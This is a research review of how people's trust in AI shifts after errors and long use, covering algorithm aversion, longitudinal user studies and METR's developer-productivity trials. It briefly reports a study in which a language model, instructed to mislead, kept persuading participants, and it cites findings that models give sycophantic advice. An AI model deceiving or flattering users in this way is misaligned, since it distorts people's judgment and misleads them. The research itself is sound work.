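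Betting on the model was the better choice in all five studies. But in the four that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make predictions, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better. Even these 610 bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The model's advantage was large in the two studies about airline passenger numbers, where its average error was about half that of the humans.

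The researchers also asked participants in the first study how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles. The table compares their average answers with the actual rates, which follow from the bonuses each forecaster would have earned.

| Forecaster | Saw neither | Saw own predictions | Saw the model's | Saw both | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
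| The participant | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People who hadn't seen the model overestimated it by about 29 points. Those who had watched only the model overestimated it by 10, so their learned distrust made their judgment of it more accurate. But they still overestimated themselves by 19 points, so they wrongly thought they were better than the model.

This doesn't explain the bets of people who saw both. On average, they still expected the model to be accurate more often than they would be, but most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. Similarly, in the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. So a lower judgment of the model's capability can't be the only reason people abandoned it. In the first study, participants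 gave their estimates after betting, and may have adjusted the estimates to fit their bets.

### Evidence that people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, including when they were predicting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

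These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people in Logg's experiments hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it perform. But seeing errors doesn't always reverse this preference. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work by Dijkstra and others in which people still preferred the advice of an "expert system" after seeing it make mistakes.

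Two meta-analyses published in 2025 show how much people's preference for AI depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales as an example. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 42% of people judging an AI would respond more favourably than the average person judging the alternative, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The researchers argue that such aversion is often an artefact of study methods, and they note in their online repository that the effect shrinks in more realistic studies. Both averages are weak evidence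 of how people's opinions change after they see an error.

Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so the researchers suggested preventing the aversion by convincing people that models can learn too. They didn't test this. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. That might increase reliance on the algorithm without making anyone's judgment of it more accurate.

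Repeated feedback can also increase reliance, at least when it is positive. When Jones and colleagues gave people feedback after each conversation, the rate at which an always-correct language model persuaded those who disagreed with it rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. For a model that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77% to 54%.

Jones and colleagues also compared language models with human advisers. Participants trusted the language models more, following them 83% of the time compared with 65% for the humans. A perfect record, compared with one with errors half the time, increased trust in the language models more than trust in the humans. This is consistent with Dietvorst's view that people hold errors against machines more than against humans, even though participants in this study trusted the machines more.

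### When an error is a good reason to stop

One error should lower a judgment of an AI's capability less when that judgment rests on more evidence. Suppose Dana expects a model to get 90% of invoices right because she has seen it get nine out of ten right. If it fails on the next one, its success rate drops to nine out of eleven, or 82%. If she had seen it get 90 out of 100 right, the same failure would lower the rate only to 89%.

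Whether she should stop using the model depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong entry costs the firm six times as much as a right one saves, she should use the model only if it is right at least 86% of the time. The new failure is a good reason to stop in the first case but not in the second. If she only wants a rough draft that she will check anyway, she could reasonably continue in both cases.

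A person who sees an AI fail also needs something better to switch to. Dietvorst's participants had to choose between a model's forecasts and their own, and both were poor. In the first study, the model missed by an average of 22 percentiles on the predictions that counted toward the bonus, and the participants missed by 27. Seeing the model make large errors gave participants good reason to expect a smaller bonus, but not to choose their own less accurate forecasts.

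A person might still prefer a human forecaster who is sometimes brilliant. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article on later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, explains that people may accept very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. This would be reasonable if only exceptional accuracy were rewarded and humans achieved it more often. But in the 2015 studies, the model was close enough to earn the bonus more often than humans were, and in the largest study it also made more perfect predictions.

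*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after encountering hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). About half (49%) said it hadn't changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. People who use language models often say their trust depends on the stakes. One participant in the study trusted the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", but 70–80% if it had to be correct.

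The participant was probably describing how willing they were to rely on the answer, not how capable they thought the AI was, since an answer doesn't become less likely to be right when more depends on it. The survey also can't show how trust changes with ordinary use, because it relied on people's own accounts and some participants first learned about hallucinations from the survey.

### How slowly trust recovers

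*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens after a system makes several confident mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

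The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. After the tenth question, it gave one group five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% or more, then went back to normal for the last 45 questions. People in this group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. Five right answers with very low confidence also reduced betting, but by less.

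The researchers repeated the experiment with different numbers of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct decisions, up to question 40 | Correct decisions, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
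| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident error by the AI system had no clear effect on betting, but three or more did. After nine errors, people became much better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but their bets rose by only 0.2 cents.

Some of this caution was justified. In the group that saw no confident errors, every answer with confidence above 70% was right. Someone who saw five confident errors would have seen only about 14 right answers at that level over the whole session, so by a simple tally, highly confident answers were right about three times in four, even if the fault never returned. But a correct bet won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who expected to be right more than half the time would have made the most money by betting all 10 cents. The bets therefore show how cautious people felt, but not exactly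 how accurate they thought the system was.

The distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors came only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on questions of that type and 0.5 cents on questions of the other type. In Vafa's pilot, by contrast, seeing one answer usually didn't change people's beliefs about an unrelated question. But Dhuliawala and colleagues showed people a run of confident errors by one system, which a person might reasonably take as a sign that its confidence scores were unreliable in general.

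Trust recovered slowly over the 45 questions, but the average session lasted less than seven minutes. The researchers suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the distrust, and trust in the housing assistant did recover within days after good sessions.

People can also distrust a language model and still find its next argument convincing. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that ended on a question participants felt unsure about, a model that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61% of them, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched answers by chance. Participants knew the model had a bad record, and rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7. They thought it about equally likely that the model had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, though it had in fact been instructed to mislead them.

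## Studies that follow the same users for days or months

Most experiments on AI errors last less than an hour, but people who use a language model at work form their opinion of it over weeks. Comparing light users with heavy ones doesn't show how that opinion develops. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), for example, university students who frequently used ChatGPT rated it as more expert and more predictable than other students did, but they may have used it more because they already thought well of it. Studies that measure the same people's opinions more than once have produced conflicting results on whether those opinions rise or fall.

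### Five days with an advice chatbot

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot once a day for five days. Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries. To test whether it matters how much a chatbot knows about its user, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions. One had no memory of earlier conversations, one received summaries of them, and one received a profile of the participant based on a long questionnaire.

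After every conversation, participants rated how competent and useful the chatbot had been. Both ratings rose over the five days, at about the same speed in all three groups. Competence ratings rose by 0.15 standard deviations per session and usefulness ratings by 0.12, which adds up to about 0.6 and 0.5 from the first day to the fifth. These standard deviations are smaller than the usual kind because they measure only how much each person's ratings varied around that person's own trend. Measured against how much participants differed from one another, as calculated from the variances in the paper, both total increases are roughly a third of a standard deviation. Someone with an average opinion on the last day would have ranked above about 63% of participants on the first.

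Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to repeated exposure. Ratings rose just as fast when the chatbot remembered nothing about its users, so the rise can't be due to the chatbot having more information about them. Dropout can't explain it either. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first conversation, 115 are missing from the analysis, mostly because they quit. Their opinions would have had to fall by nearly three standard deviations to cancel the rise among the rest.

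The topics might explain some of it, though. They went from describing an ideal relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the last, and a chatbot may simply be more helpful with a practical plan. The model could also have changed. Akbulut and colleagues name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model that wrote the profiles, but they don't name the one participants talked to or say that its version stayed the same. An update during the five days is unlikely, but it could have affected all three groups at once and looked like an effect of exposure. A fourth group that started on the third day, with the third topic, would have helped separate these explanations.

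Even if exposure caused the whole rise, the trial can't show whether it made people's judgments more or less accurate, because it had no independent measure of how good the advice was. Suppose the average competence rating rose from 70 to 76 out of 100. The later ratings would be more accurate if experienced counsellors who read the same conversations gave the chatbot 80, but less accurate if they gave it 60.

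There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and users may think a chatbot is competent because it agrees with them. Participants also felt closer to the chatbot with each session. But their ratings of how appropriate its behaviour was didn't change, which counts against the idea that they were just warming to it in every respect.

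The trial tested how readily people accepted bad suggestions. After the fifth conversation, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy ideas from an assistant. Half of the assistant's ideas were meant to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than other participants did. But nobody did this task on the first day, so the results can't show whether five days of use made people less careful.

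### Harder work with a coding assistant

Bad code often fails as soon as someone runs it, whereas people may not recognize bad relationship advice for months, if ever. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students answered the same six questions before and after an 80-minute lecture, and again after a ten-day project.

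The researchers call the first stage "immediate use", but students spent only about 13 minutes of it on a task of their own. The rest included an explanation of how language models work and demonstrations in which the instructor deliberately showed both good and bad output. For the project, students had to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. The feature would let a programmer jump from where a function is used to where it is defined.

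The table shows students' average agreement with each statement, from 1 to 5.

| Statement (shortened) | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what will happen next time I use it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when unsure it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
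| I prefer to use it for my tasks | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |

Overall trust rose slightly at each stage, but neither rise was statistically significant. Trust in Copilot's output dipped after the lecture. The clearest change was in how well students thought they could predict Copilot's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues also asked students directly whether their trust had changed. After the lecture, 49.3% said it had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, 39.4% said it had increased and 36.6% said it had decreased. The share who lost trust more than doubled, but slightly more students still gained trust than lost it, so the average could keep rising.

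Each answer covered only the change in trust during the latest stage, so a student who gained trust in the lecture and lost some during the project may still have ended up above where she started. Of the 26 students who lost trust during the project, 14 were among the 35 whose trust had risen in the lecture. Some of these 14 had probably expected too much after watching an instructor use Copilot on examples chosen for a class.

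The students' reasons support this. After the lecture, 29% of those whose trust had risen mentioned features they hadn't known about, and 26% mentioned Copilot's ability to take the surrounding code into account. After the project, 54% of those whose trust had fallen complained of incorrect code, and 31% said Copilot couldn't find the right part of the program to change. One student gave it the entire code base, but "it couldn't identify the right file".

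Students could give more than one reason, and 54% of those who lost trust said that Copilot needs a competent programmer, meaning that they had to do part of the work themselves. So did 29% of those whose trust had risen. Someone who expected Copilot to do everything would be disappointed by this, while someone who expected very little might be pleased that it could do the rest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one user described a similar mixture as "Great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism".

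Of the six statements, the one comparing Copilot's output with a highly competent person's is closest to a capability judgment, and agreement with it rose significantly during the project. So on average, students came to think Copilot more capable during the same ten days in which over a third of them lost trust in it. It is hard to say whether they were right, because the study surveyed students and did not record how often Copilot's suggestions worked. Among students who gained trust, 57% praised Copilot's correct code, while 54% of those who lost trust complained of incorrect code. Both groups could have been describing their own experience accurately, because students who worked on the same feature but wrote different prompts saw different code.

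### Trust in the model and confidence in oneself

People's opinion of a model can also change along with their confidence in themselves. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The study took only one sitting, but it measured opinions unusually often. Before each new prompt, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the model to support them with the essay and how confident they were that they could finish it alone.

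On average, trust rose by 0.111 points with each prompt, and self-confidence fell by 0.115. Participants sent fewer than five prompts on average, so each measure changed by about half a point in total. For 76.5% of participants, trust always stayed less than two points from where it started. It ended at least two points higher for 15.6% and at least two points lower for 1%.

The people whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for those whose trust was stable. This is partly because someone who starts at 6 or 7 can't rise by two points on a scale that stops at 7. The question also changed slightly after the first rating, from language models and academic writing in general to this model and this essay. Someone who distrusts language models in general could reasonably trust one with a 300-word essay.

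Self-confidence fell by two points or more for 27.5% of participants, who asked the model to edit their text more often than people whose self-confidence stayed stable. Those who lost confidence but regained it asked for feedback more often than those who didn't. Asking for edits may have lowered people's confidence, or people who were already struggling may have asked for more edits.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found the opposite effect on self-confidence. In an experiment with 300 people planning events, randomly assigned AI advice made participants more confident in both the AI and themselves. The two results are compatible because participants answered different questions. The event planners judged something they had just done, while the essay writers estimated whether they could finish without help.

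MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged news headlines and images. They were 21% better at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week, their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points. The study was about people's own skill, but someone who gets worse at recognising fake news will also notice fewer of the chatbot's mistakes about it, and may think better of the chatbot as a result.

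### Less willingness to delegate over ten months

More than 1,000 Americans surveyed in six waves over ten months became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to tell it about themselves, according to the podcast network WRKdefined's summary of an article about the survey. The decline was pronounced for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

The summary gives no figures and doesn't name the survey, but the survey is very probably one by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes an American sample surveyed six times, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. IWM's web page for the project, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI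 interaction*, lists willingness to delegate tasks and disclose information among the project's main interests.

*From Tools to Companions?*, by the institute's own researchers Luther and Sarigül, also reports a decline. People's intention to use AI started high and then fell, with a slight upturn. The researchers had expected participants to see AI more and more as a social partner, but participants increasingly saw it as a tool.

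None of this shows that people came to think AI was less capable. Luther and Kimmerle, in *Handing over the Pen?*, analysed the first wave, in which participants chose how much AI help they wanted with eight writing tasks. People who considered AI trustworthy or humanlike wanted more help, but their ratings of its intelligence made no significant difference. If perceived intelligence doesn't predict how much people delegate, a fall in delegation is weak evidence that they think AI is less intelligent. Someone may stop asking a model to write birthday messages because she would rather write them herself.

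The survey also didn't hold the AI or people's exposure to it constant. Ehrhardt explains in *From Creepiness to Delegation* that participants rated their "favorite" AI, so they could switch products, and that developers released new models throughout the ten months. The sample also included people who didn't use AI at all and so gained no experience of using it in that time. IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* had separate questions for them.

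WRKdefined describes the decline as "a calibration process", which would mean that people's expectations were getting closer to what AI could do. A survey of attitudes can't establish this without also measuring AI's capabilities. The leading models improved a great deal between September 2024 and July 2025, so people whose expectations fell in that period may well have become less accurate.

### When the novelty wears off

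The decline in people's intention to use AI could be a novelty effect. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed 114 people for over a year, found that their negative attitudes toward AI declined along with their positive ones. Disappointment should have made negative attitudes stronger, so it seems more likely that people's feelings weakened as AI became ordinary.

Their self-rated dependence on AI rose at the same time, from 6.01 to 6.87. The average increase came from the 41% of participants who reported more dependence at the end than at the start. Still, the result shows that people can come to depend on AI more without liking it more.

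In an early study from 2024, Long and colleagues followed 12 people who used generative AI for science communication for three weeks. Participants first explored what the system could do, then gradually learned to anticipate its output. After this period, when the novelty had passed, they rated the system as more useful than they had before.

The increase came mainly from participants' ability to customise the prompts. The system had probably become more useful to them, so the higher ratings may have been accurate. The study had only 12 participants, so it is stronger evidence that usefulness can outlast novelty than that it usually does.

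Familiarity can also make people more willing to delegate. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested an AI system that helps people organise events and solve scheduling problems. Participants' comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 out of 7 over the deployment, partly because they found its behaviour more predictable. Students also came to find Copilot more predictable, but many of them lost trust in it. As users learn how a system behaves, they also learn where it fails, and whether this reassures them depends on how often it fails and whether they can fix the result.

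Using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge", according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which describes a 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. The survey took place over four weeks, so it can't rule out that confident people simply use AI more.

### Why opinions rise in some studies and fall in others

The length of a study doesn't predict which way opinions will move. Perceived usefulness rose over three weeks in Long's study, while willingness to delegate fell over ten months in the German institute's survey. The number of days is also a poor measure of exposure. The five conversations in the Google DeepMind trial totaled 75 to 100 minutes. A student working on the Copilot project could easily have exceeded that in an afternoon.

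Task difficulty probably matters more. Copilot may have looked worse to many students once they moved from classroom examples to a real project, just as the accounting firm's model looked worse to Marek once his colleagues gave him the handwritten invoices.

Harder tasks lower people's estimates of an AI's ability only if people notice the errors. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but people who ask for relationship advice or help with an essay rarely have such a clear test. This may be why ratings rose in the advice and essay studies while opinions split among the Copilot students. The same explanation would also fit the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which a language model's errors made it less persuasive only when people learned the correct answers. But the longer studies differ in so many other ways that the explanation is still a guess. Researchers could test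 it by having everyone use the same model for several weeks and telling a random half which of its answers were wrong.

Dropout is a much bigger problem in the longest study, the German institute's survey, which went from 1,007 people in the first wave to 434 in the last. In the Google DeepMind trial, too few participants were missing to reverse the result. If willingness to delegate fell among the 434 who stayed in the German survey, a rise three-quarters as large among the 573 who left would have cancelled it out. It may be more likely that people who lost interest in AI also stopped answering a survey about it, in which case the true decline was larger.

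The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The advice study measured perceived competence, the Copilot study mostly trust, and the German survey what people would hand over to AI. One person's answers on these measures can move in opposite directions. In the small study *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), participants came to see AI as more reliable over three waves, while their average rating of how safe it was with their data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. Someone with both views might give a model more of their work but less of their personal information.

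The housing assistant experiment came close to measuring calibration over several days, since the researchers decided in advance which sessions would go badly, but they asked participants about trust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment on people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. The 240 participants used a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy on each of three kinds of task: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images.

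Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified. For example, if a run of errors should have lowered someone's estimate from 90% to 70%, the estimate would have dropped only to about 80%. Each person made just 30 decisions, so the experiment can't show whether people's estimates eventually reach the right level. If they do, a rise or fall over five days may be only the first part of a slow correction, and a five-day study can't show whether the estimates will stop at that level or go past it.

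## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

Running code shows whether it works, but not whether AI saved the programmer time. A developer who fixes a bug in 90 minutes with AI never learns how long the same bug would have taken her alone. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that measured how AI affected developers' speed. The developers believed AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down.

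How much a model speeds someone up depends partly on the person, so an estimate of speedup isn't quite a judgment of the model's capability. Researchers can still check it against a measurement, as they can with a capability judgment.

### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developer could use AI on.

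The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI |
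|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the tasks | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, the developers' estimate would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

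The result is much weaker evidence about other developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials could plausibly find that developers using AI take anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising. They found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of task they already knew well, so it might have helped the same people on unfamiliar code.

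### Why the work didn't correct the forecast

The developers noticed many AI errors. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. One developer used AI on a problem for at least an hour before giving up and doing it by hand. Yet their average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% to 20%, and even that small change may be due to a difference in how they were asked. The first figure comes from separate forecasts for each task, while the second comes from a single exit survey question about the whole experiment.

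The developers couldn't have learned much from their own records either. Each developer recorded how long every task took, but completed only about 15 tasks, and some tasks are much harder than others. Judging by the width of the trial's confidence interval, a developer whom AI slowed by 19% could have analysed her 15 times correctly without being able to rule out that AI had cut her time by a third or doubled it. So a developer who was fairly sure of her forecast had little reason to abandon it.

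That explains why the estimates barely moved, but not why they started too high. Noise alone would have made some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so their errors would have roughly cancelled out. The developers must have shared the outside experts' belief that AI saves time, and nothing they saw was clear enough to change their minds.

The developers may also have mistaken less effort for less time. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. They could have had good reason to, even if they had known it was slower, because it could still make their work easier.

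Developers' mistaken belief that AI was speeding them up probably contributed to the slowdown. Using AI was optional on the tasks where it was allowed, so developers could have stopped if they had realised it was slowing them down. For this reason, Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among the five most likely causes.

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time on average, but they had some idea of which tasks it would be most useful for. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected less help.

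### Hours of experience with the tool

Soon after the trial appeared, the programmer Simon Willison suggested that its result mainly reflected developers who were still learning a tool that is hard to learn. Of the 16 developers, 56% had never used Cursor before. If such a tool takes a long time to learn to use well, the slowdown might disappear with practice.

Becker and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. Those who had already used Cursor were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI didn't change the result much. The slowdown also didn't shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor.

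Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. This was the best evidence for the learning curve, but it was very weak. A quarter of all the developers were faster with AI, so there was about a one-in-four chance that the most experienced one would be among them even if experience made no difference. Then a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers about a mistake in their data: this developer had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding the second developer's tasks changes the estimate for people with more than 50 hours from a 25% speedup to roughly zero.

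Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than the trial's developers had. But he agreed that people might pick up some skills only after hundreds of hours, which the trial couldn't test.

Rush also pointed out that long experience with AI can change the baseline, which is the time a developer needs without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes with or without AI. After a year of relying on AI, she is out of practice and needs 125 minutes to do the task alone, but still 100 with AI. A trial would now find that AI cuts her time by 20%, so her estimate that AI saves her time would have become accurate, but only because she had become slower without it.

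### A second trial, and developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

METR estimated that AI changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, and that the true speedup was larger than these estimates.

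Developers had become used to AI, and more of them than before declined to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

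A trial underestimates how much AI speeds developers up if it misses the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Suppose three developers each have ten tasks, and each task would take 100 minutes without AI. For the first two developers, AI cuts six of the tasks to 90 minutes and the other four to 40. For the third, it cuts all ten to 40 minutes. The third developer refuses to work without AI and stays out of the trial, while the second joins but holds back the four tasks where AI helps most.

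| Tasks counted | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 tasks | 3,000 | 1,800 | −40% |
| Without the third developer | 2,000 | 1,400 | −30% |
| Also without the second developer's four tasks | 1,600 | 1,240 | −22.5% |

AI really saves the three developers 40% of their time, but a trial with the remaining 16 tasks would show a saving of about 22.5%. Assigning those tasks at random doesn't correct this, because the missing tasks were left out before the assignment. Dropout can distort studies of users' opinions in a similar way, but in the developer trial the people who stay away are those who expect the most from AI.

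The bias has this direction only if developers hold back tasks on which AI would actually have helped more. The first trial gives some reason to think they do, since its developers could tell roughly which tasks suited AI. METR also thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how large the bias can be.

Some of the reluctance probably came from METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50, rather than from experience with AI. Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

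Developers' refusals to work without AI complicate research on how exposure changes people's judgments. Heavy users can still estimate how much AI helps them, but researchers can't check those estimates in a trial unless the users agree to work without AI.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

Surveys avoid that problem because respondents don't have to give anything up. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean doing the same work in 67% less time.

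METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and the other four building a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, so AI has made this person 3.9 times as fast. But if the website wasn't important enough to build without AI, the value of the week's work has hardly changed.

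On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and nobody had measured their work at the time. The developers in METR's first trial also believed in early 2025 that AI was helping them, but the researchers' measurements showed it was slowing them down.

People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains, but comparing light and heavy users can't show why.

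METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. The researchers tentatively favor the explanation that staff knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates to more accurate levels. But staff might also have given the trial too much weight and lowered their estimates too far, especially because the models had improved since. Or their work may offer fewer opportunities to switch to tasks where AI is most valuable. Timing some of their work with and without AI would help settle the question.

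Other signs suggest that some answers were too high. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study to collect both estimates and measurements of AI's effect on productivity from the same people. The gap of about 40 points between the two therefore comes from 16 developers using old models. Subtracting 40 points from developers' current estimates would be a mistake, because nobody has measured whether the gap has changed.

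### Measured speedup at the end of 2026

AI very probably saves many developers time now, but no one has reliably measured how much. METR's list of research from early December 2026 includes no newer trial of developers working with and without AI.

METR has instead tried comparing two AI models, so that no one has to give AI up. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

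Everyone in the pilot worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot compared two models with each other rather than with no AI. People using Opus 4.6 were probably at least as fast as they would have been without AI, though the pilot didn't test this. If they were, Fable 5 made people at least 1.8 times as fast as they would have been without AI on this one task.

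*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a very small test with robotics developers, found that on the first of two days the developers finished 3 of 12 tasks in time with an AI agent and 9 of 12 without one.

A developer's own time is only part of what it takes to produce software. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that, among 22,000 developers, individual gains from AI persisted into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research in which AI increased the number of code changes more than the number of finished projects and releases. A developer could therefore judge her own speedup correctly but overestimate her team's if her code leaves more work for reviewers.

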